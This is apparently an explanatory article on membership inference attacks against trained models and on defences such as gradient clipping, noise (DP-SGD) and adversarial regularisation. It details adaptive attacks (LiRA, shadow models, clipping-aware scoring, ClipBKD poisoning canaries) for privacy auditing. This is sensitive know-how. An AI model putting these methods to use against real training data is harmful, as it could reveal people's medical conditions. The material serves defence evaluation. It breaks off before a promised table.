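# Adaptive membership inference against gradient clipping, noise and regularisation defences

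## What is membership inference, and what do clipping, noise and regularisation do to it?

Membership inference means working out whether a particular record was in a machine-learning model's training data. The record might be a photograph, a row of a hospital database or a paragraph of text. The attacker usually has the record already and wants to learn only whether it was in the training data. Records that were in the training data are called members, and all others are called non-members.

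Membership inference was studied in genomics before it was applied to machine learning. Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008), in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, showed that they could detect one person's DNA in a mixture from many people, even when that person supplied less than 0.1% of the total. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, trained classifiers on 10,000 retail records through Google's and Amazon's commercial services, then attacked them using only their predictions. The attacks' median accuracy was 94% against the Google models and 74% against the Amazon models, compared with 50% for random guessing.

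### The membership game

Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, wrote the problem down as a game between a challenger and an attacker. The version now in common use comes from Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*:

1. The challenger draws a training set D from some population and trains a model f on it.
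2. The challenger flips a fair coin. On one side, the challenger picks a record from D. On the other, the challenger draws a fresh record from the population that is not in D.
3. The attacker receives the record, with its correct label.
4. The attacker may query f, may draw more records from the population, and must then guess how the coin fell.

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that the attacker flags as members, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that it flags as members. Yeom and colleagues define the attacker's advantage as TPR minus FPR, which is 0 for blind guessing and 1 for a perfect attack. The attacker already knows the population, so a model that reveals a fact true of members and non-members alike, such as that smoking causes cancer, gives no advantage.

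Whether a correct guess harms anyone depends on the training set. Membership in a collection of general photographs reveals very little, but if a developer trains only on patients with one disease, being in the training set means having the disease. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a published model that predicts from routine blood tests whether immunotherapy will work against a patient's cancer. Anyone who confirms that a person's results were in its training set learns that the person has cancer. *Protecting patient privacy in clinical foundation models* (2026) makes the same point about condition-specific cohorts. Even a mixed hospital dataset can reveal where someone received care, according to *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025), though the attacker must already know something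 about the person.

Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) argue in *Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks* that the danger is overstated. They reason that if the training set covers only part of a population, somebody outside it may match everything the attacker knows about the target, so the target can deny being in it, and that if it covers the whole population, the attacker learns nothing new from membership. This argument is good when the attacker knows only an age and a postcode, but weaker when the attacker holds the target's actual chest radiograph, which is unlikely to match anyone else's. Knolle and colleagues also found that some emergency-department patients remained highly exposed when the attacker knew only basic facts such as age, sex, main complaint and vital signs.

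### Where the signal comes from

Training directly lowers the loss on the training records, or members. The loss measures how far a model's prediction is from the right answer. Other records benefit only from general patterns that carry over, so the loss tends to be lower on members. For a classifier, the usual loss is −log p, where p is the confidence, the probability that the model assigns to the correct class. Brännvall (2026) points out in *Exponential-Family Membership Inference* that the loss, the confidence and the rescaled confidence that appears below are monotone transforms of each other, so they carry the same information.

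The simplest attack flags a record as a member when its loss falls below a threshold. Yeom and colleagues showed that the advantage of attacks like this grows with the generalisation gap, which is the difference between a model's average loss on fresh records and on its training records. A large gap, or overfitting, is therefore enough for leakage, but it is not necessary. Yeom and colleagues also built a malicious training procedure whose models generalise almost as well as normal ones but reveal membership exactly. Even among ordinary image classifiers, Carlini and colleagues found pairs with identical gaps between training and test accuracy in which one model was 100 times as vulnerable as the other.

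An attacker who has the model's parameters can also compute gradients. The gradient of the loss on a record is a vector with one entry per parameter, pointing in the direction that raises the loss fastest. Training steps the opposite way, so each member pushes the parameters towards fitting it, and by the end of training the gradients on members have shrunk towards zero. *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning* (Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr, 2018) tested how much gradients add to an attack on a public image classifier that its makers had trained on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small pictures in 100 classes. Attacking through the outputs alone gave 54.5% accuracy, barely better than guessing, while attacking with gradients gave 74.3%. The paper's explanation is that a gradient has millions of entries, far more than there are training records, and cannot look the same on members and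 non-members even when the predictions do.

### Shadow models and the LiRA score

A single loss threshold for all records works badly because records differ in difficulty. A clear picture of a lorry gets a low loss even if the model wasn't trained on it, while a mislabelled picture gets a high loss unless the model was trained on it. The attacker therefore needs to estimate how the model would behave on each record if it had been trained on that record and if it had not.

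Shadow models are models that the attacker trains to imitate the target, using data whose membership the attacker knows. Shokri and colleagues introduced the technique and used the shadow models' outputs, labelled "in" or "out", to train a classifier that recognises members. Carlini and colleagues' likelihood ratio attack, LiRA, also uses shadow models, but it tests each record's membership separately.

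1. Train N shadow models on random samples of data, half of them with x in the training set and half without.
2. For each shadow model, take its confidence p in class y and rescale it as φ = log(p / (1 − p)). Raw confidences pile up near 0 and 1. The rescaled values follow a bell curve fairly well.
3. Fit one Gaussian (normal distribution) to the "in" values, with mean μ_in and standard deviation s_in, and another to the "out" values, with mean μ_out and standard deviation s_out.
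4. Query the target model on x, compute its φ, and take the likelihood ratio:

Λ(x) = Normal(φ; μ_in, s_in²) / Normal(φ; μ_out, s_out²)

Here Normal(φ; μ, s²) is the height of the bell curve at φ. In logarithms, which are easier to compute, the score is

log Λ(x) = (φ − μ_out)² / (2 s_out²) − (φ − μ_in)² / (2 s_in²) + log(s_out / s_in).

The attacker flags x as a member when Λ exceeds a threshold. Λ is a ratio because, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, thresholding the likelihood ratio gives the highest true-positive rate of any test with the same false-positive rate. LiRA only approximates this ideal test, since it uses one number from the model and assumes that the number is Gaussian.

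Some made-up values show why the fitting helps. Suppose the target's confidence on a record is about 98.9%, so that φ = 4.5, and both standard deviations are 1. If shadow models average 2 without the record and 5 with it, log Λ is 3, and the observation is about 20 times as likely for a member. For a record where the averages are 2 and 2.2, the same confidence gives a ratio of about 1.6, which is only weak evidence of membership.

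Carlini and colleagues trained 256 shadow models for most of their datasets. This takes less computation than it may sound, because a small image model took them six minutes to train and one set of shadow models serves every record, with each record in a random half of the training sets. With fewer than about 64 shadow models, the per-record standard deviations become unreliable, and the attack works better with one value pooled over all records. An offline variant is for attackers who cannot train new models after learning which record they care about. It fits only the "out" Gaussian and measures how unlikely the target model's confidence would be for a non-member.

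Newer attacks need far fewer resources. Knolle and colleagues attacked two public chest-radiograph models with RMIA, a relative of LiRA, using a single ready-made model from a different dataset as the reference. The attacks reached AUCs of 0.61 and 0.65. The AUC is the probability that a random member gets a higher score than a random non-member, and 0.5 is chance. Some of the performance above chance may come from differences between hospitals, because the members and non-members came from different ones. Knolle and colleagues note that a real attacker would face the same mixture.

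### Measuring success

Until about 2021, most researchers reported balanced accuracy, the share of correct guesses on an equal mix of members and non-members. Carlini and colleagues show its flaw by comparing two imaginary attacks. Attack A always identifies membership correctly for a known 0.1% of users and guesses at random for everyone else. Attack B is right 50.05% of the time for every user. Both have the same balanced accuracy, but attack A reliably reveals some people's membership, while attack B is useless.

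The same thing happens with real attacks. On a classifier for CIFAR-10, the ten-class counterpart of CIFAR-100, the loss threshold reached about 60% balanced accuracy. Carlini and colleagues found that it was right only 48% of the time on the 1% of records with the lowest loss, which should be the most likely members. It was right every time on the 1% with the highest loss, so the attack identifies non-members rather than members.

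They therefore report the TPR at a low fixed FPR, such as 0.1%. At that rate, the TPR is the share of members the attacker finds while wrongly flagging at most one non-member in a thousand. The table gives their results for four attacks under the same conditions. The third attack, from earlier work by Long and colleagues, makes confident guesses only about outliers.

| Attack | CIFAR-10: TPR at 0.1% FPR | CIFAR-10: balanced accuracy | CIFAR-100: TPR at 0.1% FPR | CIFAR-100: balanced accuracy |
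|---|---|---|---|---|
| One loss threshold for all records | 0.0% | 59.4% | 0.0% | 78.0% |
| Classifier trained on shadow-model outputs | 0.3% | 59.6% | 1.6% | 74.5% |
| Outliers only | 2.2% | 53.5% | 4.7% | 54.5% |
| LiRA | 8.4% | 63.8% | 27.6% | 82.6% |

Judged by accuracy, the outlier attack is the worst of the four. At a low FPR only LiRA beats it.

The low FPR also bears on a second objection from Jebreel and colleagues, which is that the game's fair coin flatters the attacker. In practice most candidates are non-members. If a fraction p of candidates are members, the share of flagged records that really are members is

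precision = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR).

Jebreel and colleagues assume a base rate of p = 10% and require a precision of at least 95%. By the formula, LiRA's CIFAR-10 figures give a precision of about 90%, which is too low. But an attacker can choose a stricter threshold. At an FPR of 0.001%, LiRA still found 2.2% of members, which gives a precision above 99%. The base rate is therefore mostly a reason to require a very low FPR. Setting such a threshold is harder without knowing which records are members. Jebreel and colleagues cite work in which LiRA's success collapsed when the attacker had to calibrate the threshold on shadow models, the membership prior was realistic and the developer had trained against overfitting.

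Even this metric can miss an exposed individual. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) describes a hypothetical "defence" that publishes whether one named person was in the training set and reveals nothing about anybody else. Over a dataset of 50,000 records, no attack on this defence could have a TPR more than 0.002 percentage points above its FPR. The paper proposes adding canaries, which are records designed to resemble the most vulnerable ones, to the training set and measuring the attack on those. Knolle and colleagues found the same unevenness in clinical data. They trained 200 models per dataset to score each patient separately, and found patients on whom the attack was nearly perfect in datasets where the overall results hardly differed from chance. The number of such patients grew with model size. On a dermatology dataset,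 where each image was counted as one patient, the attack reached an AUC of 0.95 or more on no patients with a small network and on about one in ten with a large pre-trained one.

### Clipping and noise

The best-known defence, DP-SGD, is a private version of stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Ordinary SGD picks a random batch of records, averages their gradients and takes a small step against the average. *Adversary Instantiation* (2021) describes DP-SGD as SGD with a bound on what each record contributes, followed by added noise. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) sets out the step with parameters θ and learning rate η. The batch includes each of the N training records independently with probability L/N, so it holds L records on average.

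1. Compute the gradient of the loss for each record in the batch separately: g_i = ∇ loss(θ, x_i).
2. Clip each gradient to length at most C: ḡ_i = g_i / max(1, ‖g_i‖ / C).
3. Sum the clipped gradients and add Gaussian noise to every coordinate: G = Σ ḡ_i + Normal(0, σ²C²).
4. Update the parameters: θ becomes θ − η G / L.

With a clipping threshold of C = 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to length 1 and keeps its direction, while a gradient of length 0.4 is unchanged. The noise multiplier σ sets the size of the noise as a multiple of C. Many engineers clip the averaged gradient for reasons other than privacy, usually to keep training stable. This differs from step 2 and does not bound any single record's contribution.

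Clipping limits how much one record can influence the model. It has the most effect on records with the largest gradients, which are often the outliers that LiRA identifies most easily. Clipping alone doesn't hide a record's contribution, because the clipped gradient keeps its direction and anyone who could compare the gradient sums with and without the record would see the exact difference. Noise hides that difference. Adding or removing one record moves the sum by at most the clipping norm C, and the noise has a standard deviation of σC in every direction, so in one step the record shifts the sum by at most 1/σ standard deviations. Gradients have no natural upper limit, so without clipping no fixed amount of noise would be enough to hide every record.

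What the two steps achieve together has a formal description, differential privacy. Call two datasets adjacent if they differ by the presence of one record. A randomised training procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of adjacent datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outcomes,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The inequality means that adding or removing one record can make any outcome of training at most e^ε times as likely, apart from a small allowance δ. This factor is about 1.1 at ε = 0.1 and about 2.7 at ε = 1. At ε = 8 it is nearly 3,000, which appears to rule out very little. Abadi and colleagues want δ to be smaller than one divided by the number of training records. The inequality limits how well any membership attack can perform.

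Each training step weakens the privacy guarantee, and the ε reported for a full run depends heavily on the method used to add up the privacy loss from each step. Abadi and colleagues calculated ε for a run of 10,000 steps with σ = 4, δ = 0.00001 and 1% of the data in each batch. The best previous method gave about 9.34, and theirs gave about 1.26 for the same training. A stated ε is a proven upper limit, and the real leakage may be well below it.

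The guarantee also covers only the unit that the developer chose. Knolle and colleagues trained medical models with record-level protection and found that attacks weakened as ε fell. At ε = 1, however, some patients were still more exposed than the guarantee allows for a single record, because they had contributed several records each.

### Regularisation against a simulated attacker

Strong guarantees reduce accuracy, so many developers have looked for defences that sacrifice less accuracy but come without a proof. *Machine Learning with Membership Privacy using Adversarial Regularization* (Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr, 2018) introduced adversarial regularisation, which trains the classifier alongside a second model that acts as the membership attacker. The second model learns to distinguish the classifier's predictions on members from its predictions on other records, and the classifier's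 training includes a penalty that increases with the second model's success.

Regularisation brings the model's confidence on members closer to its confidence on non-members. It does not cap any record's contribution during training or add noise to mask it, so an attacker who looks beyond the predictions, for example at the gradients, may still find a difference between them.

### What the attacker can see

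An attacker with final-model access has only the finished model, and can either query it for predictions (black-box access) or read all its parameters (white-box access). An attacker with per-step access sees every gradient or update during training. This usually happens in federated learning, where several data holders, such as hospitals, train one shared model without pooling their records. Each holder computes an update on its own data and sends it to a central server, which combines the updates and sends back new parameters. The server never receives the records, but it receives a long series of updates computed from them.

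Nasr and colleagues compared these positions in their 2018 study of gradients, using the same model architecture and CIFAR-100. White-box access to the finished model gave 74.3% accuracy. In federated training, a participant who saw only the combined updates reached 72.2%, and the server, which saw each participant's separate updates, reached 79.2%. The server can also deliberately raise the shared model's loss on a target record. If a participant has that record, its next update sharply lowers the loss again. By doing this and isolating one participant from the others, the server reached 87.3%. These are average accuracies from 2018 against undefended training, so they are better evidence of how the positions rank than of today's risk.

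Clipping and noise affect an attacker differently depending on whether it sees every training step or only the final model. With per-step access, the attacker sees a new noisy update each time a record enters a batch, and can combine the evidence across steps. The accounting behind ε allows for this by assuming that the attacker sees every step. With final-model access, the attacker sees only the end result of those steps. The protection also depends on who adds the noise. If a server adds it to the updates, the noise doesn't hide them from the server, which has already received them without it.

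Knolle and colleagues exclude attackers with access to each training step from their audit because they consider such access unrealistic when a developer deploys a model carefully. They add that federated learning does not protect against an attacker who only queries the finished model.

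## What makes a membership attack adaptive?

An attack is adaptive when its designer knows the defence and has changed the attack to counter it. The designer knows the mechanism, for example that training clips each gradient and adds noise, and the settings, such as the clipping norm C, the noise multiplier σ, the number of steps, or the penalty weight in adversarial regularisation. The designer does not know the training data or the random draws of the particular run, such as which records fell into which batch and the noise added. An attacker who had the noise values could subtract them and defeat any defence based on noise.

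Song and Mittal (2020), in *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models*, recommended testing defences against attackers of this kind, and Aerni and colleagues treat it as a requirement. The reason is that a failed attack can mean either that the record's influence is gone from the model or that it remains in a form the attack doesn't measure.

In *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales*, Jain, Upman and Gowda (2026) give a clear example by attacking tokenizers, the programs that cut text into pieces before a language model processes it. The attack tries to infer whether a website's text was in the tokenizer's training data. A tokenizer builds its vocabulary from strings that are frequent in that data, so an otherwise rare string in the vocabulary suggests that the data included a site full of it. One defence deletes these revealing entries. Against it, the original attack's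 AUC fell to 0.548, close to the 0.5 of guessing. Reweighting the same measurements for the defended tokenizer raised the AUC to 0.653, and a new score raised it to 0.694. The new score worked because text that had relied on the deleted entries now broke into fragments, which was itself a sign of membership.

The same experiments included a cap on each site's contribution, a rough counterpart of clipping. The cap seemed to work with a vocabulary of 12,000 entries, where the initial AUC was 0.523, but with a more realistic 200,000 entries the best adapted attack reached 0.725. A defence that looks effective on a small version of a system can therefore still leak on the full-sized one.

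Some papers use "adaptive" differently. *Imitative Membership Inference Attack* (2025) describes an attack as adaptive if the attacker may train shadow models after learning which records to test, which Carlini and colleagues call the online setting. An online attack whose shadow models lack the target's defence meets that definition but is not adaptive in the sense used here.

### What the attacker can change

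The most basic change is to train the shadow models with the defence switched on, because LiRA's comparison is only fair if the shadow models and the target were trained the same way. Aerni and colleagues tested five defences by training 64 models under each one and attacking every model using the other 63 as shadow models.

The attacker can also change the score. A defence called HAMP replaces a model's confidences with random values that preserve the order of the classes, which defeats an attack based on confidence but leaves the predicted class unchanged. Aerni and colleagues therefore used a label-only attack, which uses only the predicted class. They queried the model on 18 shifted and mirrored copies of each picture, and used the shadow models to learn which patterns of right and wrong answers are associated with membership.

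Finally, the attacker can choose a different record. Mislabelled pictures are usually easy to detect, but most of the training in self-supervised learning ignores labels, so a wrong label leaves little trace. Aerni and colleagues therefore attacked that kind of training with pictures from a different collection, which were unusual whatever their labels.

Shadow models can guide this choice. Carlini and colleagues measured how exposed a record is by

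d = |μ_in − μ_out| / (s_in + s_out),

which is the gap between its average scores as a member and as a non-member, relative to their spread. They added 1,000 odd pictures at a time to CIFAR-10's 50,000. For ordinary pictures d was close to 0, for pictures from another source it was somewhat larger, and for mislabelled ones it was much larger. An attacker who computes d from defended shadow models can go after only the records for which it stays large.

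Knowing the defence doesn't guarantee a good attack. *United We Defend* (2026) proposes a defence for federated learning and tests it against attackers who know it completely. The test adapted four existing attacks by aiming them at the participants' combined model, and three of them did about as badly as before. This is evidence against those adaptations, but a better one might still work.

### An example with invented numbers

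Suppose we have two records, A and B, and every score φ has a standard deviation of 1. Without a defence, A scores 6 on average as a member and 2 as a non-member, while B scores 1 and −3. When the developer trains with a defence, A's averages become 2.5 and 2, and B's become 0.5 and 0.

When the two standard deviations are equal, LiRA's log-ratio simplifies to

log Λ = (μ_in − μ_out) × (φ − midpoint) / s²,

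where the midpoint is halfway between the two averages. An attacker with undefended shadow models uses 4(φ − 4) for A and 4(φ + 1) for B. An attacker with defended shadow models uses 0.5(φ − 2.25) and 0.5(φ − 0.25). The table applies both to the average scores that the defended target gives.

| Record | Average φ on the defended target | log Λ, undefended shadow models | log Λ, defended shadow models |
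|---|---|---|---|
| A, member | 2.5 | −6 | +0.125 |
| A, non-member | 2 | −8 | −0.125 |
| B, member | 0.5 | +6 | +0.125 |
| B, non-member | 0 | +4 | −0.125 |

With undefended shadow models, B as a non-member (+4) ranks far above A as a member (−6), because the defence has raised B's non-member score from −3 to 0, and a score of 0 for B would point to membership on an undefended model. The attacker might also use undefended models to pick the threshold that wrongly flags 1% of non-members, which is a log Λ of about 1.3. Against the defended target, the attacker would then flag B 75% of the time when B is not a member, and flag A about 3% of the time when A is a member.

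Using defended shadow models, the attack scores both members above both non-members. The evidence is still weak, because with the defence membership shifts a score by only 0.5, while random variation shifts it by about 1. At a 1% false positive rate, the adapted attack finds about 3.4% of members, compared with 95% without the defence. The defence therefore works in this example, and adapting the attack makes it possible to measure how well.

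### Attackers and auditors

A membership attacker can choose whose records to target but usually cannot alter them. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues, 2026) models a strong attacker of this kind, who can train 256 shadow models on data like the target model's and approximate its architecture and settings. This attacker is not allowed to set the threshold using the target's scores on its own members, since that would require already knowing who the members are.

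An auditor looks for the worst leakage the defence allows, normally with the developer's cooperation. According to *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to private synthetic data, the auditor chooses the two neighbouring datasets and the test to get the highest lower bound on ε. The auditor may therefore insert worst-case data, as Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea did in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2020) with up to eight copies of an artificial record computed to stand out even after clipping.

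The strangest record is not always the worst case for privacy. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, point out that fine-tuning only a small part of a language model may leave that part unable to learn text too far from anything the model has seen. They had a language model write the canaries, increasing its sampling randomness to produce unusual text that still resembled the users' emails. Because these canaries contain nobody's private data, the auditor can read them and insert them many times. Testing with canaries that look like real data also gives users more reassurance about data like theirs.

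If a record planted by an auditor leaks, the defence can fail on some record, but perhaps not on any that a real person would contribute. If a determined auditor finds no leak, that is better evidence of safety than a failed attack from outside, because the outside attacker may have known too little. *The Sample Complexity of Membership Inference and Privacy Auditing* (2025) proves that, for the simple problem of estimating an average, there are natural cases in which every successful attack needs many more samples from the population than the model was trained on. An attacker with fewer samples would fail, even though the data would still be exposed to someone better informed.

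### When the attacker has to guess

An auditor can read σ, C and the rest of the recipe from the training code, while an outside attacker may have to guess them. If the attacker guesses σ too low, the shadow models memorise more than the target does, which is a milder form of the mistake in the invented example. If the guess is too high, members and non-members would look more alike than they are, and the attacker would undervalue the remaining evidence.

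Pradhan, Tobaben and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameters in Score-Based Membership Inference Attacks*, tested how much weaker an attack becomes when the attacker has to guess the target model's training hyperparameters. They fine-tuned large pre-trained image classifiers on 50 or 100 images per class from CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, then ran LiRA with up to 128 shadow models. One attacker knew the batch size and learning rate. Another guessed them by choosing the values that made each shadow model most accurate, and at a 0.1% FPR this attacker's TPR was 25% of the informed attacker's.

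A third attacker matched score distributions instead:

1. Query the target on the attacker's own data and record the average μ_T and standard deviation s_T of its scores.
2. Train shadow models under several candidate settings and record μ_S and s_S for each.
3. Keep the setting with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are:

KL = ½ × [(μ_S − μ_T)² / s_S² + s_T² / s_S² − ln(s_T² / s_S²) − 1].

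This attacker did almost exactly as well as the informed one, so keeping the learning rate secret gave almost no protection in these experiments. The attacker needed only sixteen candidate settings and trained one model under each to compare them. By the paper's formula, the whole attack requires training about 450 models, compared with 2,560 for tuning every shadow model separately.

When the developer trained with differential privacy at ε = 8, the matching attacker also had to guess the clipping norm. Its TPR fell further behind that of the attacker who knew the settings, but was still 1.4 times that of the accuracy-tuning attacker. None of the three attackers came close to the maximum TPR that ε = 8 allows.

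Guessing the wrong architecture did far more damage. When the shadow models had a different architecture from the target, both guessing attackers lost nearly 93% of their TPR at a 0.1% FPR. The loss was much smaller in 2021, when Carlini and colleagues attacked a 34-layer residual network, a common type of image model, using shadow models with 18 or 50 layers. The TPR fell only from 5% to 4%. In those experiments the choice of optimiser hardly mattered either, and the guess about data augmentation, the shifting and mirroring of pictures during training, mattered most. The two studies probably differ because Pradhan and colleagues worked mainly with a residual network and a vision transformer, which are built very differently. *Scalable Membership Inference Attacks via Quantile Regression* (2023) also found that mismatches within a family weakened LiRA only a little, while larger ones could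 weaken it a lot. An attacker who can't tell which family is right can train several kinds of classifier and pool their outputs as if they came from one shadow model, as *ML-Leaks* (2018) did.

The attacker can also guess the data wrongly. Carlini and colleagues found that the attack did no worse when the shadow models were trained on different pictures of the same kind as the target's, but its TPR fell when the pictures came from another source. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, found a much worse mismatch in news articles, which often exist in several slightly different copies. They calibrated LiRA on language models trained with neither the article nor its near-copies, then tested it on models trained on a near-copy but not the article. At a nominal FPR of 1%, the attack flagged 99.7% of these non-members as members. In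 a similar test on Wikipedia passages, the FPR rose from 1.4% to 81%, and training the reference models with the near-copies present made the attack almost perfect again. To do this, an outside attacker would have to know that the near-copies were there.

Training shadow models is sometimes impractical. Rita, Zhang and Tramèr (2026), in *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors*, replace them with neighbours, which are images similar to the target record that were not in the training data. The attacker finds or generates these, queries the target model on them, and fits the "out" Gaussian to their scores. Every score comes from the defended model, so the attacker doesn't have to guess σ or C. On three datasets, with and without defences, this recovered much of the advantage that shadow models give.

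It is difficult to choose how far the neighbours should be from the record. A neighbour that is too far away is a poor comparison, while one that is too close also gets a raised score if the model memorised the record, which hides the difference the attacker is looking for. Scoring the neighbours on a copy of the model saved early in training, before it has memorised much, reduces this problem. An auditor can easily save such copies, but an outside attacker rarely has one.

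## How can an attack keep its signal when gradients are clipped?

Clipping most weakens attacks that rely on records with unusually large gradients, such as mislabelled pictures. With a clipping threshold of C = 1, clipping shrinks gradients of length 10 and 1,000 to the same length of 1, so a more extreme record gives the attacker no extra signal.

How much a gradient's norm still reveals after clipping depends on the clipping threshold C. If C is larger than most gradient norms, clipping changes very little. *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023) set C to the smallest gradient norm recorded in an ordinary training run, so clipping shrank nearly every gradient. Almost all gradients then have the same norm, and only their directions distinguish one record from another.

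An attacker can account for clipping when computing the membership score. An auditor, who also chooses the record, can look for one whose gradient direction reveals whether it was in the training data.

### A gradient of length 10

Suppose a record's gradient has length 10, and the developer trains with clipping norm C = 1 and noise multiplier σ = 1. The attacker sees the noisy sum of clipped gradients from one step and knows the rest of the batch well enough to subtract its contribution. Let y be what remains, measured along the direction of the record's own gradient. Clipping shortens the record's gradient to length 1, so y averages 1 if the record was in the batch and 0 if it was not. In both cases, the noise in y has a standard deviation of σC = 1.

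When membership shifts y by a and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the log of the likelihood ratio is

log Λ = a × y − a² / 2.

An attacker who does not account for clipping sets a = 10, the gradient's original length, and computes 10y − 50, while one who clips the gradient first sets a = 1 and computes y − 1/2.

| Score | Mean for members | Mean for non-members | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
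| Built on the unclipped gradient: 10y − 50 | −40 | −50 | 10 |
| Built on the clipped gradient: y − 1/2 | +1/2 | −1/2 | 1 |

A log-ratio of zero means that the observation is equally likely for a member and a non-member, so zero is a natural threshold. The unclipped score exceeds zero only when y is above 5, which happens for about 3 members in 100,000. The attack therefore flags almost no members, and an evaluator could easily conclude that the defence works perfectly. With the clipped score and the same threshold, the attack flags 69% of members and 31% of non-members.

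For this one record, however, the two scores are equally powerful. Both increase with y, so they rank possible observations in the same order. If the attacker tolerates a 1% false-positive rate, the right cut-off is y = 2.33, which is −26.7 on the unclipped score and 1.83 on the clipped one. With either score, the attacker identifies 9.2% of members. An attacker who set the threshold from the scores of known non-members under the same defence would arrive at −26.7 without having to account for clipping.

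The clipped score corrects both the threshold and the comparison between records. If a second record has a gradient of length 1, clipping doesn't change that gradient, so the record's score is y − 1/2 under both methods. On the unclipped score, this record averages −1/2 when it is a non-member, while the long-gradient record averages −40 when it is a member, so the non-member almost always ranks higher. With equal numbers of both kinds of record and one threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate, the unclipped score finds 14.6% of the members with short gradients and practically none of those with long ones, or 7.3% overall. The clipped score finds 9.2% of both.

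An attack that ignores clipping can also lose power on a single record when it adds up evidence from several steps. If the gradient has length 10 at one step and length 1 at the next, the unclipped score gives the first step ten times the weight, even though both steps are equally informative after clipping.

### Copying the developer's clipping into the score

Attackers rarely know the rest of the batch, so they have to estimate what it contributes. *Some Targets Are Harder to Identify than Others* (2024) gives a score for an auditor who has the parameters after every step:

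1. Compute the target record's gradient at the parameters before the step, and clip it to length C.
2. Compute and clip the gradients of some reference records in the same way. Take their average μ and their covariance matrix K, which describes how much they vary in each direction.
3. Recover the update that the developer applied by dividing the change in the parameters by the learning rate.
4. Multiply the target's clipped gradient, minus μ, by the inverse of K and then by the observed update, minus μ. Subtract a term that grows with the target's distance from μ, as a²/2 does in the worked example.

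The final score is the highest value over all steps. The inverse of K gives the most weight to directions in which other records' gradients hardly vary, because a small shift there is easy to detect.

*Sequential Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) extends a similar likelihood ratio to DP-SGD, but its experiments estimate the mean and covariance from the unclipped gradients of 1,000 reference records at the start of training. If clipping shortens many of those gradients, the estimates overstate the size and variation of the contributions the developer summed. The attack may still rank records well, but its scores would be harder to interpret as likelihood ratios.

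The attacker also has to copy the developer's clipping rule, because developers don't all clip in the same way. *Mitigating Membership Inference in Intermediate Representations with Differentially Private Training* (2026) describes several variants, including Auto-S, which divides each gradient by its own length plus a small constant r, so that nearly all gradients end up close to length 1. With r = 0.01, Auto-S lengthens a gradient of length 0.1 to about 0.91, whereas ordinary clipping at C = 1 leaves it at 0.1. The noise and the formal guarantee are the same under both rules, since no gradient exceeds length 1. But in this example, a record that the model already fits well shifts the sum of gradients about nine times as far under Auto-S, so an attacker who assumed ordinary clipping would badly underestimate the evidence of membership.

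### Clipping-aware poisoning

Jagielski and colleagues used the idea of a quiet direction to design the artificial record in their 2020 audit. They had started with an ordinary backdoor attack, in which the attacker adds training pictures with a small white square in the corner and a wrong label, then checks whether the model has learned to connect the square with that label. This attack did poorly against clipped training, even when the developer added no noise.

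They explain why using logistic regression, a simple model that multiplies the input x by a vector of weights. The gradient for a planted record x_p is

gradient = (slope of the loss) × x_p.

The gradient always points along x_p, and the slope sets its length. In an ordinary poisoning attack, the attacker tries to make the slope large, because doubling it halves the number of records they have to plant. Clipping removes that advantage. The attacker can still choose the direction, and a direction is useful if the other records' gradients vary little along it.

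A clipped gradient is easier to detect if it points in a direction where the sum of the other records' gradients varies little. Suppose, for illustration, that this sum has a standard deviation across batches of 10 in one direction and 0.5 in another. A planted gradient of length 50 shifts the sum by 5 standard deviations in the noisy direction, but clipping it to length 1 reduces the shift to 0.1 standard deviations. A gradient clipped to the same length shifts the sum by 2 standard deviations in the quiet direction. If the developer also adds noise with σ = 1, the standard deviation in the quiet direction rises to about 1.1 and the shift falls to about 0.9 standard deviations, which is still about nine times the shift in the noisy direction.

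The variance of the other gradients depends on the model's parameters, which change at every step. Jagielski and colleagues avoid this by minimising the variance of x_p · x over the training records x, which they use as an upper bound for any model and which involves only the data. The method, called ClipBKD, then runs as follows:

1. Arrange the training data as a matrix with one row per record and compute its singular value decomposition. This produces a set of perpendicular directions and a number for each that measures how far the data extend along it. Choose the direction with the smallest number.
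2. Scale that direction to about the length of an ordinary record. The result is x_p.
3. Label x_p with the class that an already trained model considers least likely, which makes its gradient large.
4. Replace k randomly chosen training records with k copies of x_p, where k is 1, 2, 4 or 8.
5. Train the model and compare its output on x_p with its output on a blank input. If the planted label gains more than a set threshold, conclude that x_p was in the training data.

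To set the threshold, they trained 500 models with the copies and 500 without. They then measured success on a fresh set of models trained the same way and reported it as an empirical ε, a lower bound on the true ε calculated from how often the attack is right. With 500 runs and 99% confidence, this method cannot report more than 4.54, even for a perfect attack.

On Fashion-MNIST pictures of T-shirts and trousers, the ordinary backdoor reached an empirical epsilon of at most 0.11 without noise. ClipBKD did 3.84 times as well on average across the settings for that dataset. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary backdoor's empirical epsilon never rose above zero. ClipBKD also beat a simple loss-threshold attack on every dataset. For a network trained on shopping records with a formal epsilon of 4, ClipBKD reached an empirical epsilon of 0.46, compared with 0.04 for the loss-threshold attack.

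They also tested ClipBKD at three clipping norms. The table gives some of the results for two-layer networks, where "fixed" means every run started from the same initial parameters and "random" means each run drew new ones in the usual way.

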